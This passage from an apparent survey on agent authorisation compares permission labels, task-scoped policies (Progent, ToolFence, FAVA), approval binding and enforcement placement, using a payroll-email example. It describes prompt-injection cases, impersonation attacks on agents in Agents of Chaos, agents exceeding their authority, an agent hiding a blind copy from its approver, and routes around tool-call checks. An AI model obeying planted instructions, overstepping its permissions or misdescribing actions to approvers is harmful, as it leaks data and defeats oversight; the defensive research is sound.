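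With either method, someone still has to decide whether the 4% figure should leave the company, and a careless approval would defeat the labels. But both methods make each exception explicit and limit what it covers, unlike a general permission to email reports.

### Platforms that drop the labels

A label works only if every system that handles the data keeps the label attached. If the finance agent's platform saves the budget report as an ordinary file, the sales agent's platform receives the staff costs without the label that restricts them. Its check would then allow the email, even if the other two platforms had tracked the figures carefully.

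In SafeFlow's tests, incomplete tracking made attacks more likely to succeed. The success rate rose from 12.7% to 22.8% when Dai and colleagues let only three of the seven kinds of label pass between agents. Those agents all ran in one system that the researchers controlled, whereas data moving between separate platforms could lose every label.

A company could respond by treating any unlabeled file as confidential. This would stop the payroll email, but also the harmless version with the survey averages.

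## The case for permissions set by the task and widened by approval

Under the fourth view, each request determines what the agent may do, and anything beyond that needs approval from someone entitled to give it. A person would decide whether an unlabeled file may leave the company.

Most companies instead give an agent a fixed role. A sales agent, for example, can open the shared folder and email reports to customers at any time, even while it answers a question about a late delivery. If it had only the permissions needed to answer that question, it would need approval to attach a budget report.

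Shi, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Progent* that no fixed set of permissions suits an agent that does many jobs. A set broad enough for every task leaves the agent open to attack, while a set written for one task blocks actions that other tasks need. For example, an agent needs permission to send email when the user says "email Alice an update", but not when the user asks for a summary of unread messages, one of which may contain a planted instruction to send data to a stranger.

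Developers already write rules that a simple role cannot express. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied instruction files for coding agents in active open-source projects. In 90% of the projects, the files had rules about order, such as running tests before committing code. More than 40% had nested or conditional rules, such as allowing internet access only to query an official service. These figures may not carry over to sales or accounting.

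No administrator could write permissions by hand for every request, so Progent, ToolFence and FAVA use a language model to write them. They differ mainly in how they keep a misled model from granting too many permissions.

### Progent

Progent checks each tool call against a policy, a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the calls' arguments, for example allowing Slack messages only to "alice". Rules that forbid calls take precedence over rules that allow them, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. It can then stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so the agent can try something else.

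A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools. After a tool call, it may propose a new policy based on the result, which could contain a planted instruction. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the current policy *P* allows, the new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

An update that allows anything the current policy forbids widens the agent's permissions and needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, compares the two policies, so a misled model cannot disguise a wider policy as a narrower one. Attenuation, the narrowing of permissions, happens here over time instead of along a chain of agents.

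In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do whatever a certain email says. At first the agent may only search for that email. The email contains a request for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the model proposes permission to read messages and post, which someone has to approve. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name, and Progent applies this change automatically. One of the messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the model follows this instruction and proposes permission to send email, the solver detects that the policy would become wider, and the approver can refuse the change.

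A company can also set fixed policies, ranked by authority, that apply to every task. A lower-ranked policy cannot allow what a higher-ranked one forbids, so a rule against emailing files from the finance folder to outsiders would hold even if the task's own policy allowed it.

In Shi and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent's ordinary work suffered little on either. But the researchers approved every wider policy automatically, to imitate a careless user, so these results provide little evidence about the value of approval. The first policy alone lowered the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every change that widened it, no attack succeeded, although the researchers assumed a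 reviewer with strong security awareness. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies. The first policy matters most, because the solver compares each policy only with the one before it. If the first policy lets the sales agent email any file to a customer, sending a customer the payroll report never counts as widening.

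A policy can also be too narrow for the job. In *Authorization Closure Graph*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared their own system with Progent, using three newer models on simulated customer service tasks. With Progent, the models' success rates on 114 retail tasks fell from 87.7% to 63.2%, from 67.5% to 50.0% and from 80.7% to 57.9%. On 50 airline tasks, the rate rose for one model, stayed the same for another and fell for the third.

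### ToolFence

Permission to pay a bill offers little protection if a planted instruction can change who receives the money. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, therefore control where each argument of a call may come from. Their system works as follows:

1. The organisation keeps a reviewed list of its tools. For each tool, the list gives the parameters, the kind of effect (such as reading, communication, payment or deletion) and the arguments that matter for security.
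2. A language model called the compiler receives only the user's request and this list. It writes the permissions for the task and sets how many times the agent may use each one. It never reads emails, web pages or tool descriptions supplied by outsiders, so text planted there cannot influence it.
3. Each permission includes a rule for every argument. An "attested" value must come from the user's request or a trusted record. A "derived" value must come from a specified field in the output of a specified tool that the agent has called in the current session. The agent may choose a "free" value itself.
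4. Before each call, a monitor that uses no language model checks the tool, the arguments, the stage of the task and the number of uses left. If everything matches, it reserves one use and lets the call proceed.
5. If no permission covers the call, ToolFence records a proposal, which grants nothing by itself. The organisation's software or a separate language model reviews it. After an approval, the agent has to make the call again and pass the same checks.

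Suppose a user asks an agent to pay $100 to BillPay, and a planted instruction changes the recipient to Mallory. The tool and the amount are still correct, but the monitor blocks the payment because the recipient does not match the user's request. In the payroll example, the compiler could require any attachment to come from the customer's own records. The budget report would then fail the check, even if nobody knew it contained payroll figures.

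Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks with four models. It had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for the lowest, in all 15 combinations they could complete. On AgentDojo with the model Qwen3-max, the rate fell from 21.2% to zero, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only from 66.3% to 64.3%.

Tests that removed parts of ToolFence show why it needs both strict argument rules and a way to widen permissions. On Agent Security Bench with Llama 3.3 70B, removing the argument rules raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. When ToolFence could not add permissions during a task, the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% it completed with no defence.

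The weakest results came from AgentLAB, a benchmark that spreads each attack over many steps. Attacks on Qwen3-max still succeeded 29.4% of the time, down from 76.3%. An attacker can plant text in several records to make a harmful action look like a necessary step, and the reviewer may then approve too broad a permission. In a separate test, ToolFence wrongly admitted five of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a "new landlord", and checking where a value came from does not help when the attacker has already deceived the user.

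### FAVA

FAVA uses a language model only to turn the request, and any record of what the agent has done, into a structured list of the user's aim, data, actions, conditions and possible destinations. Each entry refers to the words or event that support it. Ordinary code then converts the list into a permission graph. Its nodes include data sources, tool calls and destinations, and its links show how they depend on each other. Labels such as "secret" pass along the links unless a trusted tool has removed the sensitive content.

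Before any action with an effect, an SMT solver checks the graph against the organisation's policy. The company's rule on payroll would require, for every step *v*,

¬(*H*(*v*, payroll) ∧ *A*(*v*, external email))

Here *H* means that the step carries payroll data, and *A* means that it has permission to send external email. No step may have both. A rule about order takes a similar form:

*A*(*v*, commit) ⇒ *Seen*(tests passed, *v*)

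FAVA's formal guarantee applies only once the graph exists. The solver will find every forbidden path in the graph, but it cannot correct the model's reading of the request. If the model fails to label staff costs as payroll data, the solver will not apply any payroll rule to the email. The guarantee also depends on every relevant action passing through FAVA's gateway, the software that carries out an action never exceeding what the solver allowed, and the policy itself being correct.

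When a case is ambiguous, FAVA blocks the action without asking anyone. Zhang and colleagues report correct decisions in 90.5% of 801 cases. FAVA stopped 631 of 638 forbidden actions but also blocked 69 of 163 permitted ones. It made no errors on the 225 cases with structured records or labelled traces. On the other 576, which came from tasks written in ordinary language, it allowed only three of 72 permitted actions. Its formal check was right in 500 of those 576 cases, slightly fewer than the 504 that a system would get right by blocking everything. An agent that can only be refused is of little use, and the alternative is to ask a person when a case is ambiguous.

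### When to ask, and what else to do

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software that runs agents and answers each tool call they propose with allow, prompt or deny. It first refuses calls that are always unsafe, then applies rules for the current run, the application and the chosen mode. If none of these decides the outcome, it prompts whenever the tool's own settings require confirmation. An add-on can change "allow" to "prompt".

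An agent can ask for approval before it does something irreversible, such as making a payment or sending an email. It can also ask before it sends anything to a recipient who appears neither in the user's request nor in a source the user named, and before any change that lets it do more than before. Unclear authority is another reason to ask, for example when "the team" might or might not include a customer. Wang and colleagues add consequences that the user may not have noticed. If a traveller pays a $348 fare with a $500 nonrefundable certificate, their system asks for separate approval of the $152 loss.

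A permission system can do more than allow a call, deny it or ask the user to approve it. ToolFence's reviewer can hold a call and name a read-only step that would supply missing evidence. Wang and colleagues use "minimal repair", which requests only the missing part of an authorisation. If a user has set a $100 limit for passenger B and B's new flight costs $120, the system asks whether to raise B's limit and leaves passenger A's authorisation unchanged. If the action breaks a business rule that the user cannot waive, the system blocks it without asking.

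The table applies these outcomes to the sales agent's email, along with the rewriting that OpenAgentFlow allows.

| Outcome | What happens to the email | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | It goes out with the full report | Nobody considers the staff costs |
| Deny | It does not go out | The customer gets no answer unless the agent finds another way |
| Ask | It waits for an approver | The answer takes time and depends on the approver's judgement |
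| Rewrite | It goes out without the page on staff costs | Software must identify the right page, and the reply may no longer answer the question |
| Get evidence | It waits while the agent looks up where the staff costs came from | Some platform must have kept a record |
| Minimal repair | It waits for a decision on the staff costs alone | Software must know which permissions each part of the email needs |

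Rewriting is suitable when the sensitive part is easy to remove and the rest is still useful. It is riskier when it changes the meaning, so a person may then need to approve the new version.

Asking for approval more often does not necessarily make agents safer. Wang and colleagues tested a version of their system that cancelled all earlier authority after any change and requested everything that was missing. It took an unsafe action in 18 of 150 airline runs across three models, compared with six when the system cancelled only the affected authority and used minimal repair. Frequent requests can also tire people into approving without reading.

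### Who may approve

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) describes an escalation policy as four settings: who decides, what they do, when the agent must ask and how the request reaches them. The paper gives an illustrative example, not a test, in which an email agent writes each email and then asks the person who started the task to approve it.

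That person is convenient to ask but doesn't always have the right to approve, because an approver needs authority over whatever the agent lacks permission to do. A sales manager can allow the sales agent to write to a customer, but the manager's approval should not count for disclosing payroll figures, even if the manager has read the email carefully. Otherwise the manager becomes a confused deputy, who uses authority over sales to release data that belongs to someone else.

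The same objection applies to ToolFence's reviewer. A language model may judge well whether an action serves the user's request, but it can grant only the authority that the organisation has given it. A company could let the reviewer add read-only steps but require a person to approve any disclosure of payroll data.

### What the request must show

A request that describes only the next action can hide the problem. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a case close to the payroll example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. A user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only", but a planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and the tool, recipient and file name all look right.

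Their design puts four things in front of the approver:

- the user's original restriction, word for word
- the exact tool, file and recipient
- one sentence on the combined effect, such as that the file contains raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor
- links to the recorded events that support this sentence

The software behind the request distinguishes a violation from an unknown result, so it does not treat a gap in the record as evidence of safety.

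The agent should not write the description its approver reads. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that tries to email a report to the user's boss and blind-copy an attacker. The agent's description was accurate except that it left out the blind copy, and all 15 language models acting as approvers approved the email. When trusted code generated the description from the actual tool call, it listed both recipients, and all 15 refused. The design still includes the agent's explanation, in a box marked as untrusted.

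### Tying an approval to one action

Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval offers protection only if a compromised agent cannot produce it and it covers exactly the action that runs. A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat can fail both conditions. They compare these conditions with European rules for online payments, under which the code a customer enters is valid only for the amount and payee shown.

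Their system first writes the whole action in a standard form, *Δ*, which includes the tool, every argument and the session. It then computes a digest, a short string that in practice identifies *Δ* uniquely:

*h* = SHA-256(*Δ*)

The approver's phone signs a message that commits to *h*, and a gateway outside the agent's control runs only the stored action. If the agent changes the recipient, the digest changes and the approval no longer applies. For the payroll email, *Δ* would also have to cover the report's contents, because someone could edit the file without changing its name.

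Each approval has an expiry time and works once. In *Agenra* (2026), an attempt uses up the approval even if the tool fails, so the agent cannot keep retrying under the same approval. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) points out that single-use tokens are not enough, because if a system issues a new token for the same confirmation, the agent can act twice without reusing a token. The system therefore has to count how many times each confirmation is used.

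Some jobs need one approval that covers several actions, such as sending the same notice to 20 suppliers. Kodathala and colleagues allow this if the approver fixes every argument except those explicitly left open, limits the open ones, and sets a maximum number of uses and an expiry time.

An unanswered request should count as refused. In ToolFence a pending proposal grants nothing, and Agentao cancels a call that nobody confirms. The agent can continue with other parts of the task, but it should not be able to obtain approval by asking repeatedly. Kodathala and colleagues would limit the number of requests, merge duplicates and lock out an agent after repeated refusals.

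Existing products often lack these protections. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten systems for running agents. They could measure repeated requests in seven of them, and none of the seven limited such requests within a run. They could test the link between approval and action in eight, and in four of those the action could still be changed after approval.

### The sales agent asks to send the report

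Suppose the sales manager asks the sales agent to answer the customer. The request gives the agent permission to read the customer's record, open reports in the shared folder and send a text reply, but not to send attachments. The agent decides that the budget report would explain the price rise and proposes an email with it attached. The enforcement point holds the email because sending the attachment would need wider permission and nobody could recall the email once sent.

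Suppose also that only the head of finance can make exceptions to the company's rule on payroll information. The sales manager can allow the agent to send attachments, but sending the staff costs needs the head of finance's approval. Trusted software sends the head of finance a request like the fictional one below.

| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | "Prepare the quarterly budget report and share with the team." |
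| Company rule | Nobody may send payroll information outside the company without the head of finance's approval |
| Exact action | Send one email to one named address at the customer, with this version of the report attached and no other recipients |
| Combined effect | The customer would receive salary totals from the payroll database, including 412,600 for engineering |
| Evidence | Records of the payroll query, the finance agent's report and the draft email |
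| Choices | Approve, refuse, or send without the page on staff costs |
| Limits | One use, before 17:00 today |

The head of finance, who meant "the team" to cover only colleagues, chooses to send the report without the page. This changes the action, so the software computes a new digest and shows the head of finance the shortened report to confirm. The sales manager approves using an attachment, and the email goes out. If the sales agent tries to add the missing page before the email is sent, the digest no longer matches and the enforcement point stops the email. If the head of finance does not answer by 17:00, the report stays inside the company, and the agent can still reply without it.

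This request reaches the right person only because the software has a record that the staff costs came from payroll. If the finance agent's platform had dropped that information, the enforcement point would have detected only a sales email with an attachment and sent the request to the sales manager, who might have approved it in good faith.

A company can reduce this risk by also requiring the file owner's approval before an agent sends any internal file outside. The head of finance commissioned the budget report and can find out where its figures came from, even if the file has no label. The head of finance would also have to approve the harmless version, with the survey averages. That takes some time, but the customer can still receive the report.

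## Whether a restriction keeps its meaning on another platform

The head of finance's approval covers one version of the report and one address at the customer. If the mail service can check only whether the agent may send email, it will accept any message the agent sends, approved or not. All four views require a rule agreed in one system to have the same effect in another, even when the two systems describe people, files and actions differently.

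### The mail example

Zhou and Zhang give a simple example of a restriction being lost between platforms. A user allows an agent to send one summary to one person, Alice. The software correctly records a policy that names both the summary and the recipient, but the credential it issues for the mail service contains only a general permission to send mail. If the agent sends the summary to Bob, the mail service accepts the credential as valid and delivers the message.

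The mail service has applied its own rule correctly. Checking the signature more carefully would not help, because the signature is genuine and the credential does not contain the missing limits. Attenuation would not restore them either, because narrowing "may send mail" to "may send mail until 15:00" adds a time limit but no mention of Alice.

Zhou and Zhang write the requirement that this credential violates as

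*α*(*E*(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

The symbols have these meanings:

- *P* is the approved policy, "send *S* to Alice".
- *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and enforcement rules that implement the policy. Here it is the permission to send mail.
- *E*(*M*(*P*)) is every effect that those controls allow, which here means a message with any contents to any address.
- *α* translates those effects into the policy's terms. It turns an email address into "Bob", for example, and an attached file into "*S*".
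- ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits.

The condition requires every effect the controls allow, translated into the policy's terms, to be one the policy permits. In the example, ⟦*P*⟧ contains only (send, *S*, Alice). The controls also allow (send, *S*, Bob), so the condition fails.

The condition covers everything the controls allow, so it would fail even if the agent wrote only to Alice. A test that checks only the agent's actions could therefore miss the fault. Controls that are too strict satisfy the condition. For example, a mail service that refused every message would never break the user's policy, but it would never deliver the summary either.

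A program can check the condition if three requirements are met. The policy and the tool's effects must be in a restricted logical form, such as rules over a fixed list of values. The translation must include every person or resource that a call might reach, so if an address is for a mailing list, *α* must count everyone on it. The agent must also have no way around the controls. The translation is likely to be difficult across platforms because the sender's mail service may not know who is on another company's list.

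The condition also assumes that the policy matches what the user meant. In the payroll example, the sales agent's platform could turn "share with the team" into a policy that includes the customer's staff. The platform could then enforce that policy perfectly and still let the agent send the customer the report. Zhou and Zhang treat getting the policy right as a separate obligation, and recommend that the system show the user the exact limits and record the version the user approves.

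### Effect contracts

Translating a tool call into the policy's terms requires knowing what the tool does. Zhou and Zhang suggest effect contracts, which are explicit descriptions of what a tool may read, what data it may send and to whom, and what it may change in other systems. An enforcement point could compare these possible effects with the policy before allowing a call.

Suppose the finance agent saves its budget report with a tool that also emails a copy to everyone who follows the shared folder. A complete contract for the tool would list the file it reads, the new copy in the folder, the email and its recipients. A developer could easily leave out the email, because it doesn't appear in the tool's name or arguments. The enforcement point would then treat the call as an internal save, even if a customer followed the folder. A developer could also list effects that the tool can't produce,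 which would block permitted work.

A correct contract can also become outdated. The tool's maker might start sending each saved file to an outside translation service without changing the tool's name or arguments. The company would then have to decide whether its existing permission covers the new disclosure.

Zhou and Zhang would build contracts from several sources, including analysis of the tool's code, records of what it has done and its developer's account. If the code is unavailable, a company could run the tool in an isolated environment and watch what it sends out. Zhou and Zhang would compare these findings each time the tool changes. However, a trial run would miss, for example, an email that the tool schedules for the end of the month.

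Today's tool descriptions would need a lot of work before they could serve as contracts. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) found that 775 of 2,214 servers (35%) had at least one tool whose description did not match its code, and that 11.3% of all tools had no description. The most common mismatch, at 35.4%, was a description that listed functions the code did not have. In a contract, that error would tend to block useful work rather than hide a leak, so the share of servers with dangerous omissions is probably well below 35%.

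MCP also lets servers attach optional safety annotations to their tools. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) sampled 400 servers at random from a census of 24,135 and found that 58.8% of their tools lacked these annotations. The figure was 41.5% in a curated set of servers, so choosing servers carefully would only partly help a company.

### How agents interpret the same instruction

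When a restriction reaches an agent only as text, the model has to interpret it for each platform, and may do so differently each time. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* with 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum, but the user has not authorised it to post there.

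Every task was run with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and manages its context. Nothing blocked unauthorised actions, so the results show how the agents interpreted their authority. The agents exceeded that authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness.

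The harness can change how often an agent exceeds its authority, even when the model and the tasks stay the same. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. But averaged over all four models, the three harnesses differed little, with rates between 18.1% and 19.7%. A company that moves an agent to another platform should therefore test that combination of model and harness, because the model's average rate is a poor guide to it.

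What a restriction means also depends on the settings within a single product. *AuthorityLens* (2026) proposes measuring an agent's authority separately for each operating configuration. The coding agent Codex, for example, has three: one asks the user for approval, another handles approval automatically, and the third gives the agent full access.

### *Agents of Chaos*

An agent also has to work out who is entitled to instruct it. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Agents of Chaos*, using agents that ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging services, files and tools. Each agent had an owner and took part in conversations on Discord, a chat service. The agents also had email accounts and long-term memory, and could run commands on their own virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using the agents and trying to make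 them fail. The paper presents eleven case studies, the last of which took place after those two weeks.

The agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners, provided the requests did not look harmful. One researcher told an agent called Ash that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. Ash returned 124 records, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the contents of nine emails. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number but disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email.

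In the identity test, a researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash noticed that the permanent user ID was still the researcher's and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the name as proof of identity. On the researcher's instructions, it then deleted its memory and configuration files and reassigned administrative access.

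Ash was supposed to take such orders only from its owner in both channels, but it identified the owner differently in each. In the terms of Zhou and Zhang's condition, *α* translated the same account as "not the owner" in one channel and "the owner" in the other. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions, but a Discord ID does not work on a platform that identifies people differently. A company would also need a trusted record of which accounts belong to the same person.

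Two agents with the same owner and underlying model can also disagree. A researcher asked two such agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. After the agents discussed the request, Mira said it would refuse such requests in future, but the researchers found no lasting record of this rule in its memory.

An exploratory study like this can show that a failure is possible and how it happens, but not how common it is. Shapira and colleagues were looking for individual counterexamples and did not document every unsuccessful attempt. They also let untrusted people message the agents directly, against OpenClaw's security advice, and gave the agents unrestricted use of commands. A business platform that verifies accounts properly might prevent the impersonation. The agents also resisted some attacks, such as requests to forge an email's sender.

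In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) ran a controlled test of whether agents obey the wrong person. They took tasks that agents could already complete and added a message from someone who had not set the task, such as a contact who wants a different password from the one the user chose. Across 16 models, agents failed 42.2% of the tasks they otherwise passed. In most scenarios the researchers told the agent to read the user's messages, so the figure measures how agents handle such requests, not how often they would encounter them.

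Part of the cause is the information platforms give the model. In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) traced the code of OpenClaw and three related systems. None of the four gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what the user may do. One of them, IronClaw, keeps a stable identifier for its own checks but drops it when preparing the model's input. This resembles the mail example, except that the user's identity is lost instead of the recipient. The audit does not exactly match the setting of *Agents of Chaos*, where Ash could see Discord IDs.

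Siu and colleagues then tested ten models on 135 pairs of scenarios. The scenarios in each pair differ in one fact, such as whether the system has verified who wrote a memo, and that fact determines whether the agent should carry out the request or refuse it. Without it, the two scenarios look identical to the model, and the models got both right in only 5.8% of pairs. When they were given labels showing the source of each document and a list of the user's permissions, they got both right in 49%. The added information clearly helps, but models that have it still judge authority unreliably.

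### Permissions that outlast trust

A restriction can keep its meaning on another platform and still become unsuitable while the agent works. In *SoK*, a review of agent security research, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that many different attacks exploit a mismatch between trust and authorisation. A platform grants permissions once, but how far anyone should trust the agent changes with what it reads. For example, an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes, or to collect password reset links if it follows a planted instruction.

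Their framework divides an agent's work into beliefs, intentions and permissions. It permits an action if

(*T*_B × *T*_I) / *R* ≥ *θ*

*T*_B is trust in the information behind the action, *T*_I is trust in the plan and its tools, *R* is the risk and *θ* is a threshold. The risk depends on how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo and how far its effects could spread. The agent proceeds if the score is high, the user decides if it is medium, and the action is blocked if it is low.

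In one worked example, hidden text in a web advertisement tells an agent to transfer money. Shi and colleagues assign trust scores of 0.09 and 0.3 and a risk of 1.0. The product, 0.027, is far below their threshold of 1.5. They chose these numbers by hand, and if trust scores cannot exceed 1, no transfer with a risk of 1.0 can reach the threshold, even when the user asks for it directly.

The scores do not solve translation between platforms either. Suppose the sales agent's platform gives a customer's email a trust score of 0.8 and the finance agent's platform gives it 0.2. All else equal, the same request scores four times as high on the first platform. The companies that make the platforms would have to agree on how to assign trust, just as they would on who belongs to "the team".

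The review also proves that no program can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever attempt a forbidden action. Shi and colleagues conclude that fixed permissions cannot govern agents. That conclusion is too strong, because a read-only credential, as in the mailbox example, prevents a payment whatever the agent attempts. Zhou and Zhang's condition likewise concerns what the controls allow, so checking it does not require predicting what the agent will do.

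The review's broader pattern is convincing because it fits both the mailbox attack and the identity test. Its claim that researchers have neglected defences at the permission stage is less well supported. Its main table lists no defences at that stage, although Progent, CaMeL and Fides all date from 2025. The review also gives three different counts of the papers it covers (more than 200, 87 and 81).

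### What the four views gain and lose

Credentials are most vulnerable to this problem. The attenuation rule, cap₂ ⊆ cap₁, is meaningful only if both sets of permissions describe actions in the same terms. A transaction token could name Alice and the summary, but the mail service would have to read and enforce those fields.

A governing layer needs only one version of the rule, so the risk is instead that software will misdescribe a platform's actions when converting them into the common event format. For example, a mailing list may have an address on the company's own domain but include a customer. If the software marks that address as internal, the rule against sending payroll information outside the company will not apply to messages sent to the list.

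Data labels avoid some of the translation, because a label such as "employees only" applies whichever tool handles the data. But every platform has to define "employee" the same way. If the sales agent's platform treats anyone with a company login as an employee, and some of the customer's staff have logins for a shared project, the label will let those staff read the salary totals.

Task permissions start from the user's own words, which platforms may interpret differently, so the same request could produce one policy on the finance agent's platform and another on the sales agent's. Of all the mechanisms, approvals of an exact action and transaction tokens leave the least room for a change of meaning, provided the service that carries out the action checks every detail. However, each approval or token covers very little, and someone has to specify it.

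No study described here compares the four views across platforms from different makers. Zhou and Zhang propose benchmarks that deliberately introduce faults, including the loss of limits when software turns a policy into a credential. Each task would have an explicit grant and separate rules for judging the effects, so an agent could take any permitted route. Siu and colleagues' pairs could be used to score the results, although they ran their own tests in simulated workspaces with a single set of tools.

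A test combining the two ideas could use the payroll email. Researchers would give three platforms the same approved policy and pairs of emails that differ only in whether the staff costs came from payroll or a published survey. They would test each of the four kinds of control on every pair, and in some runs remove or rename a field as the work passed between platforms. A control would pass only if it stopped the payroll version and let the survey version through. The researchers would also have to send requests directly to the mail service with the agent's credential, to find actions that the controls allow but the agent never attempts.

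A test of these controls should use a scripted agent that always tries to send the email. In *SudoBench*, even perfect blocking of unauthorised calls would have raised the share of correct pairs only to 63%, because the models often failed to carry out requests they were allowed to fulfil. A scripted agent would keep those failures from counting against the controls. If credentials passed the test when every field was intact but failed when the recipient was missing, the fault would lie in the translation between platforms. If all four kinds of control failed whenever two platforms used different identifiers for the same person, a shared record of identities would matter more than which control was used.

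## Whether every route can be checked, and by whom

A restriction can keep its exact meaning on every platform and still fail, because a check applies only to what passes through it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit for OpenAgentFlow.

### Routes around a check on tool calls

An action can miss a check on tool calls in at least five ways:

- The agent runs code. The check receives a request to run a script, but not the files the script opens or the servers it contacts.
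- The agent uses a browser. Its tool calls are clicks and keystrokes, and the same click can open a report on one page and send it on another.
- Agents share files or services. One agent saves a file, and another program acts on it later.
- Nobody has registered the agent. An employee connects a private assistant to the shared folder and a mail account, so its actions never reach the company's checkpoint.
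- Another organisation runs the agent. The company can check what it sends to a customer, but not what the customer's agent then does with it.

Confining each agent separately does not close the third route. In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated through a service they shared (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*).

Surapani and colleagues call unregistered agents "shadow agents". These agents often use an employee's access or a shared key, so the mail service cannot distinguish them from any other program using that key. They may also lack checks of their own, since the toolkits Dantuluri and Sundi reviewed provide none by default. Surapani and colleagues recommend an inventory that lists each agent's tools, data sources, sub-agents and accountable person. They also warn that a burdensome registration process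 leads people to build agents in secret, so registering has to be easier than avoiding it.

An inventory can become outdated during a task if an agent installs a plug-in or connects to a new tool server. Surapani and colleagues suggest tying an agent's credentials to a digest of its instructions, model, tools and memory. Any change would invalidate the credentials until someone authorised the agent again. But an agent's memory changes constantly, so a company would have to decide which changes should require new authorisation.

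### Where to put the check

The review by Surapani and colleagues describes six places where software can check an agent's action.

| Place | What the check can use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the model | The proposed tool and its arguments | Calls made by another route miss it |
| In the software that coordinates the agents | The task, its earlier steps and its sub-agents | It works only within one agent framework |
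| Around each tool | The arguments of the call | It misses hidden side effects |
| At the tool's server or gateway | The token, the operation and the resource | It may have no record of the task or of where the content came from |
| In the operating system | Files, network connections and running programs | It cannot tell whether an email suits the task |
| In the service that carries out the action | The resource and the operation | It often identifies only the holder of the credential |

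Checks near the model have more information about the task than checks near the resource, but they are easier to avoid. In one of the review's examples, a user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. Only the coordinating software, if it records where content came from, can connect the resulting email to the invitation. But if a sub-agent sends the email by another route, only the mail service can refuse it. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in several places.

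Zhou and Zhang point to three systems that cover routes a check on tool calls may miss. AgentBound confines the programs that provide tools, ceLLMate checks a browser's requests, and ZTAC checks which file or program a request actually reaches.

### AgentBound

An MCP server often runs on the user's own computer with all the user's permissions, so a tool for looking up maps may also be able to read private keys. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) puts each server in a container, an isolated environment with its own limits on files and network connections. A manifest lists the kinds of access the server needs, using terms based on Android's app permissions. The user approves the details, such as one folder or one web address, and the container blocks everything else without requiring changes to the server's code.

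AgentBound stopped all nine test attacks that tried to reach system resources outside the policy. In one, hidden code in a map server replaced Google's address with an attacker's, and the container blocked the connection. Attacks that stayed within the policy succeeded. For example, one server's tool description contained instructions for the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a different server, which was allowed to make transfers. The container added an average of 0.6 milliseconds or less to each operation, and up to about 400 milliseconds when a server started.

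The protection depends on the manifest. Bühler and colleagues had language models write manifests for 296 popular servers, sent 96 of them to the servers' developers, and reported that 80.9% were accurate. But 74% of the developers never replied, and the 80.9% corresponds to 17 acceptances and four rejections.

Better evidence comes from comparing the generated manifests with ones that two of the researchers wrote for 48 servers. The two sets agreed on 787 of 816 entries, although many of those were easy, since few servers need a camera or microphone. Of the 29 errors, 23 left out a permission, which would block useful work but would not give a server too much access.

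If the sales agent's mail tool ran in such a container, it might have permission to contact only the company's mail provider. Malicious code in the tool could not upload the budget report to another server. The agent could still email the report to the customer, because that email goes through the mail provider.

### ceLLMate

Rules that block particular browser actions are easy to get around. When Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked a browser agent from going directly to the website Hacker News, the agent could still search for the site and click on the result. Their system, *ceLLMate*, therefore checks the requests that the browser sends to a website, whatever click or keystroke caused them.

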